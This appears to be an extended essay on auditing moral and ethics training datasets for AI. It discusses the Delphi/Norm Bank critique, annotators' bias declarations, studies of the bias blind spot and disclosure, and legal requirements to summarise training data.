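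Jiang and colleagues deliberately include both moral norms and social conventions. They defend this broad definition by citing moral psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates the two. That is a reasonable defence of including records about manners, but it doesn't cover records about allergies, which aren't conventions.

The mixture matters to an auditor because different claims need different checks. An auditor can compare the religious rule with the church's teaching and the advice about pregnancy with medical guidance. Talat and colleagues note that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists accepted moderate coffee drinking during pregnancy. There is no comparable authority on whether it is rude to ignore a friend's call. If each record named its source, an auditor could sort the claims before checking them.

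### The dispute about whose judgements these are

The first Delphi paper described its data as diverse, and Talat and colleagues counted 16 uses of the word. They considered three possible meanings: varied moral views, annotators from varied backgrounds, and varied text. The Delphi paper offered no evidence for the first two and only examples for the third. Talat and colleagues also doubted that datasheets would settle whether the data was diverse, since even detailed demographic information might not reveal how much annotators' moral views differed. The Delphi paper did not indicate that anyone had asked the annotators about those views.

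Their main objection would remain even if the source of every record were fully documented. They compare the Norm Bank with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the measured weight. There is no such measurement against which to check an average of moral opinions, and that average can be plainly unjust. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views.

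Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a descriptive model, which reports what people think without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues reply that a model that answers "it's wrong" tells people what they ought to do, whatever its developers call it. They add that nobody can be held to account for such an answer, because the workers who supplied the judgements don't know how the model uses them and the model can't defend its answer in an argument.

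The journal version is much more specific about the annotators. Jiang and colleagues say that the judgements come mainly from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants. They release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents and say Delphi isn't ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They also respond to the view that morality is too personal to teach to machines, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that found similar moral rules in many societies.

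Here Jiang and colleagues largely concede the critics' factual point about who the annotators were. They had no direct access to the original annotators and could report only what the earlier papers had recorded, which shows how hard it is to document data after the fact. The two sides still disagree on the other point. "Most US participants would call this wrong" is a report of opinion, but Delphi's actual answer is "it's wrong", and a user has to know about the training data to read that answer as a report of opinion.

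Outsiders can request the Norm Bank through a form that limits its use to research. Other academics can therefore check the findings, but a journalist or campaign group might not qualify.

### What the tracing could not explain

Knowing where the Norm Bank came from did not reveal what Delphi had learned from it. To find out, Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", that combined 38 rights based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. They counted each statement Delphi disagreed with as an error.

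Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements. The error rate was highest, at about 6%, for statements about groups defined by wealth or class, including rich people as well as poor and homeless people. Delphi made no errors on statements about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. A reader who knew only that most annotators were educated white Americans would have struggled to predict this pattern.

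Wording also affected the error rate, which fell to 0.2% when Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is. No list of sources could have shown whether the errors on those statements came from this or from prejudice.

Delphi's answers about other cultures were also uneven. It correctly classed kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. An auditor who had read about the annotators might have expected the mistake about India, but probably not the correct answer about Vietnam.

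Part of the explanation may lie outside the Norm Bank. Delphi started as a language model already trained on a large collection of text and then on common-sense questions. After fine-tuning on 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training records, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the full set raised this to 93.2%. Either the Norm Bank is so repetitive that a small sample contains most of its information, or the model had already learned much of what it needed. In the second case, even a complete history of the Norm Bank would leave out the text that shaped many of Delphi's verdicts.

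Other researchers therefore questioned Delphi directly. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) probed the model's moral philosophy, and *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) examined Delphi's answers on controversial US political issues.

### Annotators who describe themselves

Talat and colleagues' complaint that nobody had asked the annotators about their moral views doesn't apply to *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025). This dataset for testing how models judge hate speech contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Annotators decided whether each tweet expressed a moral concern, chose up to three categories such as harm or betrayal, and highlighted the words behind each choice, so a reader can see some of the reasoning behind a label.

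Before they began, the annotators answered questions about their politics, religion, income, sexual orientation, personality and moral values. Trager and colleagues say they provide this data for other researchers to use. The paper itself summarises it for the whole group, which leaned liberal and had higher household incomes and more education than average.

The same disclosures show that only five graduate students labelled the whole dataset, two working on Portuguese and one on each of the other languages. Trager and colleagues report that hate speech in English and Italian emphasised degradation, while hate speech in Portuguese and Persian more often involved unfairness. They interpret this as a cultural difference, but with so few annotators per language, it could also be a difference between individual annotators.

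It could also come from the choice of tweets. The Portuguese tweets date from the day a Brazilian justice minister resigned in April 2020, while the Italian ones are mainly about politics and immigration. The two people who labeled the Portuguese tweets agreed well, although they had discussed their disagreements first. For the other languages, nobody can calculate how often a second person would have chosen the same label.

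A small group of annotators also creates a privacy problem. When one person labels all the Persian tweets, a full profile of the Persian annotators describes only that person, and colleagues may well recognise them. Compilers who want detailed bias declarations may have to recruit more annotators or publish less about each one.

MFTCXplain also lists the earlier datasets its tweets came from and how many it took from each. These numbers add up to 2,977, which leaves 7 Persian and 16 Portuguese tweets without a listed source. The gap may be a harmless error, but outsiders can find it only because Trager and colleagues published the figures.

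### Quotations, edits and stated aims

Each entry in Moilanen's dataset of religious teachings has a source and contains a quotation from scripture, a simplified principle, tags for its themes and some interpretation. A reader can compare the principle with the quotation and object if the principle seems to distort it.

The catalogue description calls the dataset "a selection" but has no bias declaration and doesn't explain how Moilanen chose the passages. Scriptures also discuss war, slavery and punishment, so readers need to know how Moilanen decided what to leave out.

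*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) identifies its sources and states their slant. It contains 709 fables and short stories, compiled to test whether models can pick the right moral from five options. The paper describes the stories as "primarily drawn from Western literary tradition", and Aesop is the main source. Each story initially came with a moral from its author or translator. For example, "The Wolf and the Crane", in which a wolf refuses to reward a crane for removing a bone from the wolf's throat, has the moral "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". The story is also listed with its number in the Perry Index, a standard catalogue of Aesop's fables, so a reader can look it up.

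Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the original morals that they thought reflected outdated values, because a model or a person might reject the right answer for being unappealing. They report that 152 fables, about a fifth of the collection, needed a new moral or a new wrong answer, but this figure doesn't separate out the replaced morals.

The replacements make sense in a reading test. They would matter more if a developer used the fables to teach a model traditional morality, since a moral that appears to be Aesop's could be a modern compiler's. Readers can tell from the label "Western" where the stories come from, but not that morals were replaced. An edit history that kept both versions would show what the compilers considered outdated.

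The collection Hyperstition for Good offers much less detail. Its public introduction has only two sentences, the first of which describes a focus on animal welfare, the capacity of non-human beings to feel, and "prosocial ethical frameworks", with the aim of supporting the alignment of advanced AI models. According to the second, developers may use the data for training.

An auditor who learned that a developer had used this animal welfare collection would know to test the model's answers about animals. But the introduction names no compilers or sources, and the collection's focus doesn't reveal its compilers' views on every question about animals. They might all oppose factory farming and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. An auditor would have to examine the individual datasets or contact the people who compiled them to find out what a particular record claims and on whose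 authority.

### Verdicts written by a language model

Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, began with 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums. They justify the choice of forums partly by noting that Hendrycks and colleagues used similar material for ETHICS, so the reliance on Reddit that Talat and colleagues criticised has continued. They acknowledge that some posts may be exaggerated or invented and that they cannot check.

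A language model then filled in 13 fields for each post, including the person's intention, the consequences, the ethical principles involved and a final verdict of morally right, wrong or grey. The model also wrote summaries and made up new cases that resembled the real ones. Aijaz and colleagues publish their instructions to the model and the original, summarised and expanded versions of the dataset, so readers can compare a summary with the original post.

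A verdict's source is harder to trace. The paper lists 15 fields for each case, but none records which model filled in the others, which forum the post came from or how that forum's users voted. A reader could mistake the model's verdicts for those of Reddit users, as with Zeng and Mai's merged dataset.

Eight ethicists reviewed the model's work on 32 cases, about 0.2% of the posts, and agreed with it fairly well. Even if the 32 were a random sample, an estimate from them of the share of faulty verdicts could be off by as much as 17 percentage points, compared with five for a sample of 400.

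Aijaz and colleagues say the sample may be too small to support conclusions about the whole dataset. They also compared the model's responses with the top comments on 1,000 posts and found that the two largely agreed. This is useful evidence that the model can predict what Reddit users think, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Where the model and the commenters disagree, an auditor has no annotator to ask why.

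## Evidence on whether people can declare their own biases usefully

An auditor can rarely question the people who compiled and labelled a dataset, so their bias declarations may be the only account of their leanings. Declarations help if people know their own biases, if what they declare predicts what they put in the data, and if readers then adjust for the biases correctly. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments and datasets of offensive language, and only a few studies use moral judgements.

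### Knowing one's own biases

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They may have rated themselves lower because they thought Stanford students reason well, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. This group gave themselves an average of 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap.

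The students claimed no such advantage on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues argue that people eventually notice these failings, whereas a biased judgement feels like an accurate one. In a survey that fitted this explanation, 76 airport travellers thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but about equally prone to more noticeable ones. However, the less noticeable biases also tended to be the embarrassing ones, so vanity may account for part of the difference.

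Another of their experiments came close to asking for a bias declaration. The researchers asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people do this and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79, or 24%, accepted that they had rated themselves too highly. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and a few said they had been too modest. Some of these 60 students may have been right, but they made up two-thirds of the whole group, and at most half of a typical group can be better than its middle member.

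These were small samples, mostly from one university. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the classmate survey with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and found a slightly larger blind spot. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person, was 1.0, compared with 0.86 in the original. They also repeated the experiment on admitting bias, and only 9 of 43 students in Hong Kong (21%) and 109 of 621 online workers in the United States (18%) admitted it. Unlike in the original, people also thought themselves less prone than others to procrastination and the other noticeable failings, though that gap was only about a third as large.

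A compiler who reports few biases isn't necessarily a better or worse thinker than one who reports many. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire on 14 biases and scored each person by subtracting their rating of themselves from their rating of the average American. The scores had little or no relation to intelligence or decision-making ability. People with high scores, meaning a large blind spot, gave less weight to advice and benefited less from training against a different bias. Scopelliti said that only one of 661 participants reported being more biased than average, according to HRreview's *Many people believe they are less biased than their peers*.

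More recent research suggests that people have more insight into their own judgments and choices. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 classic biases, then asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their answers correlated with the measured influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many participants were almost perfectly accurate. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* compared people's accounts of how they had made a choice with the process inferred from their choices. Across five studies, people were often highly accurate, and more accurate than informed observers.

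The two sets of results are compatible, because people can know which biases affect them most and still believe that everyone else is more biased. The newer studies also asked about a task participants had just finished, while a compiler may write one declaration to cover months of work.

Compilers can reduce the problem by declaring facts about themselves instead of judging their own objectivity. In the example about eating animals, Compiler A can report having been vegetarian for ten years without knowing how this affects the choice of passages. A statement such as "my diet did not influence the selection" is much less reliable. None of these experiments tested moral commitments. Compilers may know these better than their errors of reasoning, since people often argue openly for their moral views.

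### Predicting labels from people's traits

Even a true declaration of bias is useless to an auditor if it has no connection with the data. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of such a connection. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and completed questionnaires about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the five prejudiced posts (correlation −0.51). Conservatives also found them less offensive (−0.37), while people who considered hate speech harmful found them more offensive (0.45).

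The best predictor in this study was racist beliefs, which Sap and colleagues measured indirectly, with questions about whether racial inequality exists and about resentment towards minorities. They also found that the scores of PerspectiveAPI, a popular program for detecting toxic language, matched the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale better than those of people who scored low. An auditor of that program would want to know about annotators' racist beliefs, but a voluntary declaration would probably leave them out.

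The correlations describe each person's average rating of five similar posts. Predicting one label on one text is harder, and researchers measure success at it by the share of variance explained. Suppose two vegetarians and two meat-eaters rate how wrong it is to eat animals, from 1 to 5. The vegetarians answer 5 and 3, and the meat-eaters answer 3 and 1. Someone who knew only the overall average, 3, would guess 3 for everybody and make errors of 2, 0, 0 and 2. The squares of these errors add up to 8. Someone who also knew each person's diet would guess 4 for the vegetarians and 2 for the meat-eaters, and be wrong by 1 each time, so the squares would add up to 4. Diet therefore explains half the variance:

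R² = 1 − (squared errors knowing the trait ÷ squared errors without it) = 1 − 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets of subjective judgements. Annotators' known traits, mainly demographics such as age and gender, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in those judgements. Two of the datasets record how acceptable people found an action, so they are direct evidence about ethics data. In Social-Chem-101, the largest source of the Commonsense Norm Bank, demographics explained 9.7% of the variance. Knowing an annotator's demographics would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing a label by about 5%. In a smaller dataset of situations judged by volunteers from 87 countries, demographics explained only 0.5%. The situation being judged explained much more, about a third of the variance in the first dataset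 and half in the second.

Hu and Collier suggest that moral and political beliefs, which most of these datasets did not record, might explain some of the rest. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100, and to complete questionnaires on their demographics, moral judgement, values and empathy. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

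| What people judged | Ethics data? | Source of the figure | Variance explained by people's traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions in Social-Chem-101 | Yes | Hu and Collier | 9.7% |
| Acceptability of actions, judged by volunteers in 87 countries | Yes | Hu and Collier | 0.5% |
| Social bias in the Social Bias Inference Corpus | Partly; the Norm Bank includes it | Hu and Collier | 3.1% |
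| Toxicity of posts in Sap and colleagues' larger set | No | Hu and Collier | 4.5% |
| Harmfulness of requests to an AI system | Closely related | Li and colleagues | 2.3%, or 6.9% with combinations |
| Choice of US president in 2012 | No | Hu and Collier | 71.9% |

The figure for the election shows that the method can detect strong effects. People's politics and background predict their vote well, because both parties have loyal groups of supporters, but predict their judgement about one awkward family dinner much less well.

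A low figure for a whole dataset can hide a strong effect on one subject. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, and annotators' diets explain half the variance on 20 claims about animals and none on the other 980. If annotators disagree equally on every claim, diet explains only 1% of the variance overall. An auditor who ignored diet for that reason would miss its effect on the animal claims. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Sap and colleagues' data, conservatives rated prejudiced posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites studies in which people from different countries judged the same moral scenarios differently, so the 0.5% in the table doesn't mean that culture never matters.

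In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such subject-specific effects in four datasets of harmful language. They tested up to 19 traits of annotators, more than 300 features of the texts, and combinations of the two. Their statistical method pushes weak and uncertain effects towards zero and keeps only those that stand out. In two of the datasets, no trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one dataset, age affected ratings more among people with strong political views, and in opposite directions for liberals and conservatives.

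The other two datasets gave somewhat more support to asking people about their attitudes. In one, Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators into random halves and analysed each half separately. The only trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was how much people valued protecting others from harm, as measured by a moral questionnaire. In the last dataset, the best predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether they were content to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Those answers are so close to the rating itself that an auditor would learn little from them about why the person gave it.

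In one dataset, Maurer and colleagues also found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to texts with many misspellings, slang words or foreign characters. They concluded that this was an accident of sampling, in which Hindu annotators happened to receive more of those texts and tended to rate them as not hateful. An auditor who had only the annotators' declared religion and their labels might have mistaken the accident for a religious difference.

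Traits can also appear to predict how people label because they identify individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict the labels of 2,614 annotators in five datasets, none of them about ethics. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions for people whose earlier labels the model had seen. Adding an identification number instead improved them much more, and combining the two brought no substantial further gain over the number alone. Demographics hardly helped to predict the labels of new annotators. The earlier improvement had come mainly from people whose unusual combination of traits identified them. This suggests that an auditor can learn more from a compiler's previous records than from a description of the compiler.

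Demographics are also a poor substitute for moral views. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of the moral side of "cancelling" people online, gave its annotators a moral questionnaire and found no significant relationship between their scores and their demographic traits. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than region or culture does. It also reports that annotators in research on four language tasks gave answers inconsistent with their own earlier ones about 25% of the time, which limits how well any declaration of bias can predict their judgements.

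All these studies measured how people label texts that someone else chose. A compiler also decides which texts to include and how to word the claims, so a compiler's commitments could affect the dataset much more. The low figures for annotators may therefore understate how much a compiler's declaration could predict. MFTCXplain collected its annotators' moral and political views, but it has too few annotators to establish even whether those views predict their labels.

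### How readers respond to a disclosure

A reader who learns that a compiler is vegetarian has to decide how much to discount the compiler's claims about meat. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of correction, in which the source of bias was money. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jar more closely and sent the guessers a suggestion. Some advisers were paid more if the guessers were accurate, and others if the guessers guessed high. Some guessers whose advisers profited from high guesses were told so, and those advisers knew in advance that the guessers would be told.

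| Adviser's payment | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still ended up higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers found exaggeration more acceptable once the guesser had been warned, and that those who expected guessers to discount their advice could inflate it to compensate.

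A compiler could react in the same way. After declaring a commitment to animal welfare, Compiler A might feel free to choose more passages against eating meat, reasoning that readers know what to expect. The experiment shows only that this is possible, since compilers are seldom paid according to what readers conclude. Its finding about the guessers applies more directly, because readers of a bias declaration, like the guessers, know the direction of the bias but not its size.

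Readers can also discount claims that don't deserve it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and disclosed funding. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had paid for the trial as when a public agency had, and industry funding lowered their opinion of rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Some suspicion of industry funding is reasonable, but a rigorous trial has safeguards that should reduce it. Similarly, a reader might distrust every claim from a religious compiler, even those a second person had checked against the source.

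Disclosure has clearer benefits when people can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or refuse an incentive to give biased advice. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to refuse it, which let them report that they had no conflict. A rule requiring declarations might lead a compiler to refuse money from a meat producer. It can't lead compilers to give up a religion or a moral conviction, but once they declare one, the project can give the records on that subject to someone else or add a second compiler.

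Together, these results support using a declaration to decide what to check. An auditor who reads that Compiler A is vegetarian can take a larger sample of A's claims about animals and compare the paraphrases with their sources. The auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the bias, and can accept the claims unchanged if they are fair.

### The dispute over positionality statements

Social scientists have argued about positionality statements, which are much like bias declarations. In these statements, researchers describe their standpoint, such as their background, social identity or political commitments, and how it may have shaped the research. The argument concerns published studies, but most of it applies to datasets too.

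Supporters of bias statements say that writing one makes researchers think about choices they would otherwise take for granted, and gives readers context that the results alone don't provide. *Reflexivity in Quantitative Research* (Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall, 2023) argues that a researcher's standpoint influences which questions seem worth asking and how to interpret the answers, even when the data are numbers. It recommends reflecting on this throughout a project. People who design documentation for datasets also say that writing it prompts reflection. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on such documentation and found that designers were often unclear about how it would produce its benefits.

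Savolainen and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that positionality statements can't be credible, because the standpoint that biases a researcher's work will also bias how they describe that standpoint. They add that science corrects bias through criticism by many people, which doesn't require knowing each author's background. In their view, the statements encourage readers to judge a study by who wrote it instead of by its evidence and reasoning.

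Research on the blind spot supports their point about credibility, but the point applies mainly to people's statements about what influenced them. A standpoint is unlikely to distort a factual statement, such as that someone trained as a priest. Their reliance on criticism works well for an argument that readers can see in full, but less well for a dataset, because critics can't judge the passages a compiler left out unless the compiler logged them. Where such a log exists, the compiler's biography matters less. The doctors' treatment of rigorous trials illustrates why the worry about judging the person is justified.

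Other critics worry that the statements can harm the people who write them. Massoud (2022), in *The Price of Positionality*, argues that self-identification can put researchers from marginalised groups at greater risk than others, because they may face prejudice once readers know who they are. An annotator of ethics data who declares a lack of religious belief, or an opinion on abortion or homosexuality, could in some countries face trouble at work or with the law. A project can limit the risk by giving individual declarations to the auditor in confidence and publishing only totals for large groups.

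Compilers may also declare their biases just for show. In *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, Gani and Khan (2024) warn that researchers may reinforce their own authority by declaring their privilege. A compiler could publish a frank list of biases without changing how they select material. This is harder to do if the declaration must name the subjects those biases affect and the steps the project took in response, such as having a second reader for every paraphrase about animals. An auditor can check whether the project took those steps.

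### Measuring leanings instead of declaring them

Questionnaires avoid some of the weaknesses of a free-form declaration. Everyone answers the same questions, so an auditor can compare people, and nobody has to judge how their views affected their work. Questionnaires can also reveal beliefs that people wouldn't volunteer, as the scale measuring racist beliefs did. But respondents can give the answers they think look best, and a general questionnaire may miss what matters for a particular dataset. Li and colleagues could explain only a small share of the variance, which suggests that scores on moral questionnaires are a weak guide to individual judgements.

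*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a method that compresses a sample of someone's ratings into a short written description of their values, which a language model then uses to predict their other ratings. The original sample was the most informative for these predictions, followed by the written profile and then demographics. The profile kept more than 70% of the useful information in the sample. Grouping people by their profiles also explained differences in ratings better than the most predictive demographic grouping. A project could publish profiles like these next to compilers' own declarations so that readers could look for discrepancies. The profiles would need checking too, since a model can misdescribe a person's values.

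The most direct method is to give the same records to people with opposed views. For each post in their larger set, Sap and colleagues collected two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. A reader can see where the groups disagree on a post without knowing why or estimating anyone's bias from a description.

This method can also separate a compiler's leanings from the material the compiler worked on. In the earlier example, Compiler A's claims condemned eating animals more often than Compiler B's, but the two may have been reading different traditions. Suppose both compilers examine the same 200 passages that condemn eating animals and decide separately which to include. They agree on 150. Of the other 50, A alone includes 40 and B alone includes 10. If both were equally inclined to include such passages, the 50 disagreements would split roughly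 evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The auditor now knows that the two compilers differ and has 50 passages to read.

The comparison doesn't show which compiler selected more fairly, and it can't detect a bias that both share. Two compilers who disagree about eating meat may both have trained in utilitarian ethics and leave out the same religious arguments. A few annotators also represent a whole group poorly. When Maurer and colleagues compared two random halves of the same annotator pool, which had similar backgrounds and annotated the same texts, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both.

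Cost also limits opposed labelling. At six labels per record, a dataset the size of ETHICS would need about 780,000 labels. Compilers' declarations can make the method affordable by showing which claims are worth the expense, such as those about animals if several compilers are vegetarian, or those about euthanasia if most belong to one church.

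## Surveys of what dataset makers actually document

Talat and colleagues could trace much of the Commonsense Norm Bank because the papers on its five source datasets described where the text came from and, in some cases, who labelled it. Researchers have since counted how often dataset makers supply such details. Their surveys cover language and machine learning datasets in general rather than ethics datasets. They record whether the makers provided these details but do not assess whether the details are true.

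### What papers report about annotators

For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues examined 1,603 papers that appeared from 2018 to 2025 in the main publications on natural language processing (NLP). They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "manual annotation". Because one paper may describe several labelling tasks with different annotators, they counted each task separately, 2,667 in all.

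A language model read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test it, the researchers coded another 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%).

Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, and the number of items labelled for 86.0%. They released the annotators' instructions for only 34.1% of tasks, and reported the annotators' command of the language for 24.0% and their training for 18.7%.

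Missing annotator instructions would be a serious gap in an ethics dataset. Annotators can label the same story differently depending on whether they are asked "Is this action wrong?" or "Would most people call this action wrong?", and a reader without the instructions can't tell which question they answered.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked separately at subjective tasks, such as labelling hate speech or political stance, which are the closest in their survey to moral labelling. Papers on these tasks gave annotators' demographics somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting was no better overall. Of the hand-coded papers, 41 (about a quarter) covered subjective tasks, and none of these reported annotators' politics. The researchers recommend that papers on such tasks report annotators' political orientation, age, gender and nationality. Their list doesn't include moral or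 religious views.

They also gave each task a score for completeness:

score = details reported ÷ details that apply to the task

If 14 details apply to a task and the paper reports 7, the score is 0.5. The score excludes details that don't apply, so a paper loses nothing for omitting a measure of agreement when the task had only one annotator. But the score weights all details equally, so a paper gains as much by stating the number of items as by publishing the instructions.

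The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the organisers of the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist to prompt authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. The score went up slightly that year and then rose more slowly than before, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement. It may still have had some effect, because authors may already have started to change their habits after another major conference introduced a similar checklist in 2021. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a question about bias on a conference form would by itself produce many useful bias declarations.

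Papers that created a dataset documented their annotators better than papers that used people to evaluate a model's output. The overall percentages may therefore understate how well compilers document a new ethics dataset. But the keyword search favoured papers that featured annotation prominently, so the percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole.

Surveys of this kind have become cheap. Processing the papers with the model cost €8,300, or about €4 for each of the 1,995 it screened, while hand-coding 61 papers took about €6,300 of staff time. At €4 each, covering papers on the 45 ethics datasets that Clausen and colleagues found could cost about €200. The method would first need categories for the source of each claim and the compilers' commitments.

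### What the download page contains

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked only the web pages from which people download datasets, because a developer may download a dataset without reading the paper about it. They took 25 of the most popular datasets from each of four public collections, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, and checked each page against a list of information based largely on the datasheet questions. Very few pages had more than half of the information. The study was first published in 2023, so it describes somewhat older practice than its 2025 date suggests.

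| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| How people have already used the data | 95% |
| What a record consists of | 92% |
| Who created the dataset | 86% |
| Why they created it | 57% |
| How they collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| Who did that work | 11% |
| Who paid for the dataset | 6% |
| Possible biases or offensive content | 3% |
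| Unsuitable uses | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Many of the neglected items concern values and context, such as funding, biases and unsuitable uses. Makers also neglected technical matters, and none of the pages listed corrections, so reluctance to discuss values can't explain all the omissions. Rondina and colleagues suggest that makers write for people who want to use the data and pay less attention to how they built it or what happens after release. An auditor needs to know about both, and needs access to older versions of the dataset.

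The forms that websites provide also strongly affect what makers document. All the pages on OpenML and UC Irvine stated a licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face let makers select tags for who sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and 44% of its pages included this information, compared with none on the other sites. More compilers would probably record their sources and declare their biases if these sites had fields for them, though some would copy an old answer or write "N/A", as the makers of data cards did.

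Neither survey shows how often datasets record their compilers' moral commitments or attach a source to each record. Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied annotators, not compilers, and the list that Rondina and colleagues used has no item for either practice.

Details can also disappear after the makers have supplied them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins and licences of training data, studied this problem in text datasets. According to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024), information about where data came from and how people may use it often gets lost or confused as developers repeatedly combine datasets into larger collections. A developer may then train a model on data that doesn't suit the task.

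### What the law requires

Until recently, all such documentation was voluntary. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, better known by its bill number, AB 2013, has since 1 January 2026 required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
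- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points, or of labels if the data has them
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose
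- when the developer or others collected the data
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated

The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, according to National Law Review, so the law applies even to ethics datasets that a developer uses only late in training. A company that fine-tuned a model on the Norm Bank might have to disclose that the data had labels such as "wrong" and "okay", but it wouldn't have to disclose who chose them.

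An earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset". Legislators replaced this with the high-level summary, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets may still defeat the law's purpose. Such a summary could list the sources without showing which one supplied which dataset.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the policy group Open Future welcomed the form's coverage of every stage from pretraining to final alignment, but criticised its broad size ranges and how little information it requires about licensed data.

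OpenAI has published a summary under each law. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words and doesn't name any datasets. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the European form, runs to seven pages, and covers one model and its later releases.

| What an auditor of ethics data would want | California's law | EU form | OpenAI's answers |
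|---|---|---|---|
| Names of datasets | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary | Large public datasets by name, and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| A source for each record | Not required | Not required | None |
| Who wrote or labelled the data | Not required | No specific question | "Human trainers and researchers", vendors and "experienced professionals" |
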